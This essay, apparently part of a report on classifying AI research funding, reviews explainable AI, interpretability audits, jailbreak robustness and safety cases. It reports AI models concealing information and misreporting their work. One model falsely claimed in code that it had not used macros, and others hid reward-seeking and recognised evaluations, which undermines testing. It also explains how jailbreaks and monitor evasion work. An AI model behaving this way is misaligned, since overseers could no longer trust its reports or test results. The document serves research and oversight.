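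Silva and Oduro's data give some reason to doubt that safety researchers have moved toward the concerns of ethics. They checked whether abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. Among safety papers, 10.6% did in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025, compared with 78% of ethics papers over the whole period. Their definition of safety is narrower, so this doesn't refute the finding about wording. Still, such a shift should have raised the share among safety papers by more than 0.7 percentage points.

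Researchers in each field rarely engage directly with the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the full papers and score how seriously each one discusses the other field and how far it combines ideas from both. They labeled 95.4% of the papers "disengaged". That word is too strong, because they define disengagement as deliberate refusal, and a paper could get the label just for being about something else. The scores are also fairly subjective. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own judgments agreed only moderately with the model's until they read its explanations and revised some of theirs.

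In 59 of the remaining 163 papers, the researchers engaged with the other field and tried to combine the two sets of concerns. In another 32, they mainly attacked the other side, for instance by arguing that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be in this second group.

The 59 bridging papers tend to focus on human values. About 31% propose remedies that involve moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers proposes a remedy for poor robustness, while 20% of disengaged papers do. So researchers hardly ever discuss how the two fields' concerns fit together in work on robustness, which nearly every definition of AI safety includes.

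### Using this evidence to classify grants

A funder that counts every grant on a topic both fields study would treat different kinds of research alike. For example, one grant might fund work on keeping a hospital's triage software fair as its patients change, and another might fund work on keeping an AI agent within its instructions in unfamiliar situations. Only the second project is about advanced AI. The first might produce a method that helps with the second, but the shared topic is not evidence that it will.

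Sorting grants by recipient would work no better. A study of biased hiring software doesn't become research on advanced-AI risk because its author once wrote a paper with a safety researcher, and someone with no connection to the safety community can develop a technique that is useful for safety. Transformer reports a complaint among language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing methods. If the complaint is accurate, those methods were relevant to safety before anyone in the safety community had worked with their inventors.

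Co-authorship data are more useful for checking the claim that trustworthy-AI grants train people who later turn to advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller label 2,328 authors as mixed, which shows that many researchers use the vocabulary of both fields. But each label combines everything a person published between 2020 and 2025, so the labels don't show who moved from ethics to safety, who moved the other way, and who did both from the start. They also don't include funding. Testing the claim would require putting each author's papers in date order, matching the names to NSF's award records, and comparing grant holders with similar researchers who had no grant.

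## Does explainable AI research help people oversee advanced AI?

Funding counts tend to combine explainable AI, which aims to explain a system to its users, with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the system's inner workings. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, used a single interpretability category, which made up about 2% of NSF's AI funding. Combining the two makes sense if research on explanations for users also helps people oversee advanced AI.

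### What DARPA's program tried to do

The best-known public program in this area is DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to create AI systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. In a presentation for prospective applicants, DARPA described the end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. A good explanation would let that person say "I know when to trust you" and "I know why you erred". Typical users were an intelligence analyst who gets tips from a data-analysis system and an operator who sends an autonomous system on a mission.

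Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. Together they ran user studies with about 12,700 participants. The program manager, Turek, lists the main findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. However, the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make people do worse.

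The program's managers concluded in 2021 that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that researchers still lacked good ways to measure whether an explanation works. They also thought that fears of an AI apocalypse had become a distant curiosity. So the program never aimed to reduce risks from advanced AI, and it can count as AI safety research in the narrow sense only if its methods or findings transfer to advanced AI.

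### How feature attribution assigns credit

Many explanations for users rely on feature attribution, which divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a bank's model gives loan applicants half a point for every $10,000 of income and takes off two points for each missed payment, but ignores missed payments after the second. With income *x₁* in units of $10,000 and *x₂* missed payments, the score is

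S = 0.5·x₁ − 2·min(x₂, 2)

An applicant with an income of $60,000 and five missed payments scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the bank turns her down.

The simplest method calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. The gradient is 0.5 for income but zero for missed payments, because slightly more or fewer than five missed payments would not change the score. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives income a credit of 3 and missed payments a credit of 0, even though the missed payments caused the refusal.

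A method called integrated gradients avoids this mistake. It starts from a baseline, here an applicant with no income and no missed payments, and moves in a straight line to the real applicant. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance moved:

credit for input i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the line

The gradient for missed payments is −2 for the first two-fifths of the line and zero after that, so it averages −0.8. Multiplying that average by the five missed payments gives −4.

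| | Income | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −4 | −1 |

The credits from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The baseline's score is zero here, so the credits add up to her score. But they depend on the baseline, so her income would have received a different credit if the bank had compared her with a typical successful applicant.

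### Attribution maps that ignore the model

For image classifiers, researchers usually present attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that received the most credit. These maps can be convincing because they often trace the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the model has learned.

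In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, until the network had lost everything it had learned. In their second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains the model should change substantially in both tests.

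Plain gradient maps did change, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM stayed the same in the first test, no matter how many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the answer soon bore no relation to those in the original map.

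*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The case against guided backpropagation is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2018. But a person looking at a map still can't tell whether it explains the model or just outlines the picture, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the map to oversee an AI system.

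### How researchers look inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability starts from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes while it processes text. A single number rarely means much because, as Anthropic explains, each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept such as a legal term or a particular bridge. A circuit is a group of connected features that carry out part of a computation.

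The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. It takes an activation *x* and converts it into a much longer list *z*, in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry in *z* stands for one candidate feature. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activation by adding up the features that are switched on, which gives an approximation *x̂*. Training minimizes the average of this loss over many activations:

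L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, so it penalizes using many features at once. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. For one small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 candidate features, 32 times the length of the original activation. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature.

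The name researchers give a feature is only a hypothesis, which they test by changing the network's internal state. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the company turned up a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began talking about the bridge. If the model's output hadn't changed, the feature might still have accompanied mentions of the bridge, but researchers would have had little reason to think the model used it.

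A case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how researchers can trace part of a circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which the model received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The researchers traced the features involved and found that the model had already worked out a number ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

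### Different questions about a model

| | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| User | Applicant, doctor, analyst or operator | Developer, auditor or safety researcher |
| Question | Why did the system produce this output? | What is the model computing, and does that match what it tells people? |
| Model | Often a classifier built for one task | Usually a language model, including some at the frontier |
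| Test of success | People understand the system better or make better decisions with it | Changing the internal state changes the model's behavior as predicted |

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a general-purpose AI agent that secretly favors customers of one insurance company. The rejected applicant asks for an explanation and is told that she missed five payments, which is true and shows her what to improve. Every other rejected applicant may get an equally good reason, because the agent only has to be lenient with the insurer's customers and strict with everyone else. None of these explanations would reveal the preference. An auditor might find it by comparing thousands of decisions, as fairness researchers would, or by looking for signs of the insurer in the agent's activations.

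### Has the model noticed the test?

Concealment already affects safety testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to find dangerous capabilities before release. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

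In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for internal representations of being evaluated. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that features related to evaluations became more active during training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on suppressing these representations. Suppressing them raised a misalignment score from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong post. The original 0% was probably too low, although suppressing part of a network can also cause bad behavior by damaging the model.

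Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a more direct method for the audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. They rewarded a description more when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on a test of whether the model does destructive things while coding, these descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that the model recognized it was being evaluated, though the model never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

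Because nobody can check these figures against what the model really "believed", the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations toward a representation of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. So the measure can indicate which tests a model is more likely to recognize, but the percentages themselves are not reliable. The descriptions also contain invented details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text, and the researchers trust a claim more if it recurs across several words.

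In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edit back into activations and added it to the model's internal state. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random change of the same kind. An explanation that merely sounded plausible would be unlikely to have this effect.

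Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. Anthropic reported that awareness of being evaluated shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

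The direction of the effect can vary between models. In experiments on smaller open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that pushing a model's activations toward "evaluation" made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what happened with Sonnet 4.5. Random changes had no such effect.

### Can interpretability find a hidden objective?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their method could uncover a concealed aim in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had the new descriptions but not the training data, compared with less than 3% without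 the descriptions, even when it had other interpretability tools.

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected those habits. When the auditor could search only the model's initial training text, which contained a made-up paper about the grader's flaws, it easily found the cause with keyword searches. Interpretability was more useful when the auditor couldn't find the cause in the data.

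A larger test was less favorable to interpretability. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it had learned not to confess, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They let an AI investigator chat with each model and use up to one extra tool at a time. With chat alone, the investigator identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

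Interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. In one group of runs, they helped the investigator detect hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone, but two of the prompt-only tools succeeded in 15.

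AuditBench did not include the text descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, so the two results don't conflict. Both studies used models with implanted behaviors, which may be easier or harder to find than aims that arise on their own. For now, looking inside a model is a useful addition to questioning it, but usually not the most effective way to find a hidden behavior.

### When simpler tools do better

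A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts fairly well, scoring up to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small trial of a sparse autoencoder found features related to formatting instead of a clear feature for being tested. This is modest evidence that probes work better than sparse autoencoders, because the trial used only the smallest model. Korznikov and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders performed poorly on practical tasks.

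Their own experiments suggest a reason. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four rebuilt the activations reasonably well. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Autoencoders could easily miss a concealed aim that affects a model's behavior only occasionally.

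Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on activations from real language models, but kept some parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how easily people or models could interpret their features (0.87 against 0.90), and just as well on editing a model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). So a good score on these tests does not show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

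*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that scrambling the part of an autoencoder that turns features back into activations left scores practically unchanged on three of six standard tests. The other three, including one that requires editing the model, detected the damage.

In response to such difficulties, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has proposed that researchers worry less about fully reverse-engineering models and judge their tools by how well they perform on practical tasks related to safety. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports this proposal but points out that it doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a task had stopped being a good stand-in for safety.

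### What carries over from explainable AI

The mathematics of attribution is the clearest case of transfer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the answer 491, they used gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to it. This calculation is closely related to the one for the loan applicant, with internal features in place of income and missed payments. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, Anthropic also used gradients to pick out the important features in its audit of Mythos Preview.

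Methods for testing explanations also carry over. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones, much as Adebayo and colleagues had compared saliency maps from trained and random networks. In both cases, explanations that looked good depended less on training than expected. Researchers would be wise to run a similar check before relying on a new auditing tool. Tools can also move in the other direction, as when Anthropic tried its feature-steering method on social bias.

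DARPA's program produced one result that is close to safety auditing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool that helps people find image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the available automated systems. A backdoor resembles a hidden objective in that the model behaves normally until a particular situation arises. But image triggers are much simpler than an agent's aims, and Turek presents no evidence that the tool works on language models.

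DARPA's user studies may also be relevant. Participants had trouble when explanations took too much effort to interpret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues similarly found that good evidence often failed to help their investigator, because the investigator didn't use the tool, got distracted by noisy results or drew the wrong conclusion. Human overseers of advanced AI will probably face the same problem on a larger scale. But the investigator was an AI model, so the similarity doesn't prove that lessons about people will transfer.

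The argument against relying on explainable AI research to oversee advanced AI is that most research on explanations for users assumes the model isn't concealing anything. Researchers can study whether a doctor can follow a diagnosis or whether a driver trusts a car without any method for detecting deception. Greater trust could even be harmful if the model is concealing something. A more basic limitation is that attributing an output to inputs doesn't reveal the intent behind it. Mythos Preview was once told not to use macros in a coding task, used one anyway, and added a line to its code stating that it had not. An attribution method might show that the instruction about macros influenced that line, but not whether the model meant to mislead the grader, as descriptions of its activations suggested.

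A reasonable count of AI safety research would therefore include work on testing explanations and on attribution inside language models, but not every project that makes decisions easier for users to understand. Even mechanistic interpretability has a mixed record so far. Critch gave it 8 out of 10 for usefulness against extinction risk in 2020, before almost all of this evidence existed. The best argument for a high score today is its use in detecting a model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

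### What to look for in a grant abstract

Researchers use both "explainable" and "interpretable" for work aimed at end users and for work aimed at oversight, so the intended user is a better guide than either word. DARPA's program would be easy to classify this way, because its call describes an end user who needs to understand a system's decisions. An abstract about auditors who need to check a model's behavior before release suggests oversight work.

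How researchers plan to test success is probably the best single clue to whether a project is explainable AI or mechanistic interpretability. If they intend to measure satisfaction, trust or the accuracy of people's decisions, the project is most likely explainable AI. If they intend to suppress or edit an internal representation and predict what the model will do, it is mechanistic interpretability. An abstract that mentions hidden objectives, backdoors or models that recognize tests also shows that the researchers don't assume the model's good behavior is genuine.

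These clues can conflict. One project might trace circuits in a small image classifier, while another might run a user study in which people try to catch a frontier agent lying. To classify such projects, it helps to consider which system each one studies and what an overseer could do with the result. The user study would count toward a total for research on advanced-AI risk, even though its methods come from explainable AI. The circuit project would need some evidence that its method works on larger models to be counted.

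## Do robustness research and safety engineering for cars, aircraft and medicine carry over to advanced AI?

Robustness was the largest area of trustworthy AI in the Federation of American Scientists' sample of NSF grants, with about 6% of AI funding. Much robustness research, like most safety engineering, began with systems that do one job, such as reading road signs. Their value for advanced AI depends on how much of each still works for general-purpose models that anyone can talk to and agents that act on their own.

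### How trained models fail

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A vision system trained on dry California roads may do badly in a Norwegian winter. Ordinary training doesn't guard against this. Developers look for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss

E₍x,y₎∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ]

where D is the source of the training examples, x is an input, y is the correct answer and L measures how wrong the model is. Nothing in the formula refers to any other source of data, so a model can have a very low average loss on D and still fail in the snow. Collecting more data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave the example of Tesla, which had gathered petabytes of driving data and was still struggling with robustness.

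Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model gets them wrong. This works because tiny changes add up. For example, a simple classifier might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels (on a scale from 0 to 1) by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction changes the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by only about 0.01. Deep networks are more complicated, but attackers can still use the gradient to find the harmful direction for each pixel.

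### Training against the worst case

The standard defense is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a contest between an attacker and a developer:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of allowed changes. For images, researchers often let each pixel change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range.

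During training, a program alters each image in small steps that increase the loss. If a step takes the total change outside S, the set of permitted changes, the program brings it back inside. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered images, and the cycle repeats. If the loss ends up small for every change in S, no permitted attack can succeed.

Nobody can calculate the true maximum loss for a large network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, which suggested that the search came close to the maximum. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small color photographs. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

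Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the robustness of image classifiers as largely unsolved after a decade. Many defenses seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Researchers broke more than 50 defenses from leading conferences this way, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

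### From image classifiers to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a language model's safeguards, for example to get help with a weapon. Developers search for prompts that get through, then train the model to refuse them, which is the same two-step loop they use for images. In a newer variant, they search for harmful changes to the model's activations instead of its input. Attacks can also transfer between models, as they do with image classifiers. Researchers have developed attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones.

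The mathematical guarantee did not carry over. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and measure with language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image makes the label wrong. A jailbreak can use any text, so there is no natural set S. There is no agreed loss L either, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the output, but attackers can fool that model too. Text also consists of separate words, so gradients are less useful for finding better attacks, and skilled people still find worse failures than automated attacks do.

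Some of the best recent results come from narrowing the problem again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the protection comes from classifiers that monitor the conversation rather than from the model's refusals. A probe that uses little compute screens the model's activations in every exchange and flags suspicious exchanges for a second check. The second check uses more compute and combines a probe with a separate classifier.

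Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. None found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for Anthropic's 2025 version.

The comparisons between earlier designs are less convincing. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against classifiers that examined inputs and outputs separately, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against one that examined them together. If both designs were equally vulnerable, the second would still do this well by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts working outside the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for a later two-stage design that had no probes, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

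Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. One type of attack reduced a model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. But Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

The older research therefore seems most useful for safeguards that use a classifier with a narrow task. A grant for making image classifiers robust could plausibly help developers build better monitors for advanced AI, but it is much less likely to help them make a general-purpose model refuse every harmful request.

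### Would companies do this research anyway?

In his 2020 ranking of research areas, Critch gave robustness to distribution shift 1 out of 10 for its usefulness against extinction risk. He argued that robustness has never been especially neglected in the history of automation and is unlikely to become so, because companies can't sell AI products that break in unfamiliar conditions. He rated its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicted 1 for 2030. He made a partial exception for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

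Anthropic's classifiers are some evidence for this view, because the company paid for the research and had commercial reasons to make the safeguards cheap and unobtrusive. The 2025 version added 23% to computing costs, which made it harder to deploy.

Companies have the strongest commercial incentive to prevent failures that annoy customers. A driver notices if a car can't handle snow, but most customers would never notice that a chatbot had become slightly more helpful to a terrorist. Companies have other reasons to prevent that, including regulation and their own principles, but they have much less commercial reason to pay for protection against rare harms to other people.

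Hendrycks agrees that many people already work on adversarial robustness and gives it his lowest rating for neglectedness, but he says parts of the field get too little attention. Most researchers study attacks they have specified in advance, while a real adversary might use an unfamiliar method and spend far more on it. Academics also rarely study large models because they can't afford the computing power.

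He particularly worries about AI systems that put pressure on other AI systems. If one model scores how well an action serves human values and another tries to maximize that score, the second may exploit mistakes in the first instead of doing what people want. Monitors have the same weakness. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool an automated scorer when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so research on making scorers and monitors harder to fool would address a failure that has already occurred.

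Independent testing is another gap. Outside researchers discovered that many defenses for image models didn't work, but attacking a large language model takes much more time and money. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* therefore predicts that many researchers will lack the resources or incentive to do it. A company has little reason to pay outsiders to publish its products' failures, so public money could do much to fill this gap.

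Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need different protection because users who run them on their own computers can leave out the surrounding classifiers. Researchers have tried to make the models themselves resist harmful retraining, but Rando and colleagues note that others have broken many of the proposed defenses. A company that sells access only through its own servers has little commercial reason to work on this problem.

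Critch would value robustness research more if it accounted for the many agents and institutions that surround an AI system. Companies probably also have little commercial incentive to study this, because no single company is responsible for how its agents interact with everyone else's.

His objection is good grounds for not giving public money to research that companies would do anyway. This may apply to many projects on noisy data, the largest category in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. It is a weaker reason for leaving a project out of a count, because a defense against weapons-related jailbreaks reduces advanced-AI risk whoever pays for it. A total meant to show what governments spend on such research should include a grant for that defense. An estimate of how much difference the spending makes should mark the grant down if a company would otherwise have done the work. (Some robustness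 scores also rise with general ability, which is a separate reason for a discount.)

### How engineers keep failures rare

Robustness is a property of the model, while functional safety covers the whole product, including its sensors, ordinary software, operators and emergency controls. Engineers first decide what the product is for and where people will use it. They then look for hazards, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as potential sources of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

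For example, a hospital pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein could give a tenfold overdose. The engineers first try to make this impossible, perhaps by using a reservoir too small to hold that much. If they can't, they make it less likely with a second dose check, or less harmful with an alarm that brings a nurse quickly. They log each hazard and what they did about it. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk must then do so or pay for further protection.

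The amount of effort depends on what could go wrong. Standards differ between industries, as these examples show.

| Field | Standard | How engineers grade the danger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | They rate the severity of possible injuries, how often the situation arises and whether people can still avoid harm. This gives an integrity level from A to D. | Level D brings the strictest requirements for design, review and testing. |
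| Aviation | DO-178C | They give software a level from E to A according to the worst effect of its failure on the aircraft. | For level A, they trace requirements down to the code and test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. |
| Medical devices | ISO 14971 | They estimate the probability and severity of harm from each hazardous situation, including foreseeable misuse. | Manufacturers reduce the risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and keep collecting data after the device is on sale. |

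The aviation standard shows why these methods are hard to apply directly to neural networks. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the lines of code that control whether the landing gear is lowered. In a trained network, such decisions depend on millions or billions of numbers, so a test that runs every line of its code reveals very little about what the network has learned.

Self-driving cars also have an operational design domain, which specifies the conditions the system can handle. It might be limited to certain city streets, speeds below 40 miles per hour and weather without heavy snow. Outside those conditions, the car should hand over control or stop safely. This gives engineers a practical way to handle distribution shift, because they don't have to make the car work everywhere if they can reliably keep it within known conditions.

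Finally, the engineers may put their reasoning and evidence into a safety case. A British military standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals and left companies to show how they would meet them. Offshore oil and the railways adopted the approach after their own disasters, and high-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

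Safety cases can fail badly. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, an official review showed how they could become paperwork that did little for safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that requiring safety cases makes industries safer, and that people adopt them largely because the idea seems sensible.

### Why road testing isn't enough

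It may seem simpler to test a product until everyone is satisfied, but this doesn't work when failures have to be very rare. Suppose a self-driving car causes p deaths per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without causing one is approximately

e^(−pn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the test has to be long enough that a car with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing. For a test of length n, that chance is e^(−pn), and setting it to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p.

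In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. To show that its self-driving car does better than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take almost 14 years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. A larger commercial fleet could finish sooner, but it would expose the public to a risk the company had not yet measured. After each major software update, it would also be unclear whether the earlier miles were still valid evidence.

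Aviation authorities generally want catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

Engineers get around the problem by combining tests with knowledge of the design. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Testing each system to the 100,000-hour standard takes 300,000 hours, which a manufacturer can do by running many copies at once. But the calculation is valid only if the systems fail independently.

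The arithmetic is similar for AI agents. Critch considers a type of AI operation that happens a million times. For even a 55% chance that none of them ends in disaster, each one must be about 99.99994% safe. By the formula above, demonstrating that level of safety would take about five million tests without a single disaster. A developer could run that many short automated tests, but it is harder to make sure that the tests resemble real use and that the agent behaves in them as it would elsewhere.

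### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers on advanced AI began serious work on safety cases in 2024. *Safety Cases* (2024), one of the founding papers, lists sixteen arguments developers could make and rates them for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems. No argument received the top rating on all three criteria, but monitoring was among the highest rated.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started a program the same year to write sketches of safety cases, focusing on loss of control. Its partners included two frontier AI companies and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research. AISI thought capability tests were enough for the models of the time because those models couldn't cause the most severe harms. It said nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models.

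In 2025, Google DeepMind tested whether several frontier models had the skills to pursue hidden goals without being caught. The models passed two of five challenges on stealth and three of eleven on situational awareness (understanding and using facts about their own circumstances). The company concluded that the models weren't capable enough to pose severe risks of this kind.

An AI system under normal oversight may not need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm, which weakens any argument that assumes it does. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. The update had privileged access, and ordinary checks failed to catch the fault. An AI agent that writes or installs software could have the same access, and the same kinds of checks could fail.

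Members of the University of York's long-established safety case group have been among the most persistent critics of early attempts to write safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers mostly test a finished model and argue from the results that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers don't rely on testing alone, because they can also point to decisions made throughout development that reduced the risk.

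To show the alternative, they outline a safety case for two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each, they look for evidence from development, release and later use. Habli and colleagues add that a model can't be judged apart from its surroundings, and they combine arguments about the model with arguments about the larger system and about ethical trade-offs, such as whether a safety measure is unfair to some users.

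By 2026, safety cases had become part of company policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one before the external release of any model that reaches a "critical capability level". Models that greatly speed up AI research also need one before high-risk use inside the company. But Google put the level for stealth and situational awareness in a lower category, "tracked" capabilities, which requires a risk assessment but not a full safety case. The lighter requirement is odd, since this level is meant to identify models that might significantly undermine human control.

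Google also departs from ordinary safety engineering when it decides how much risk to accept. If a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That prediction is reasonable, but a carmaker could not defend poor brakes on the grounds that a competitor also sells cars with poor brakes.

Anthropic publishes a related kind of document called a Risk Report. The first under the third version of its safety policy came out in February 2026 and covers several types of catastrophic risk and the company's measures against them. In April, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers, but didn't require it to do so.

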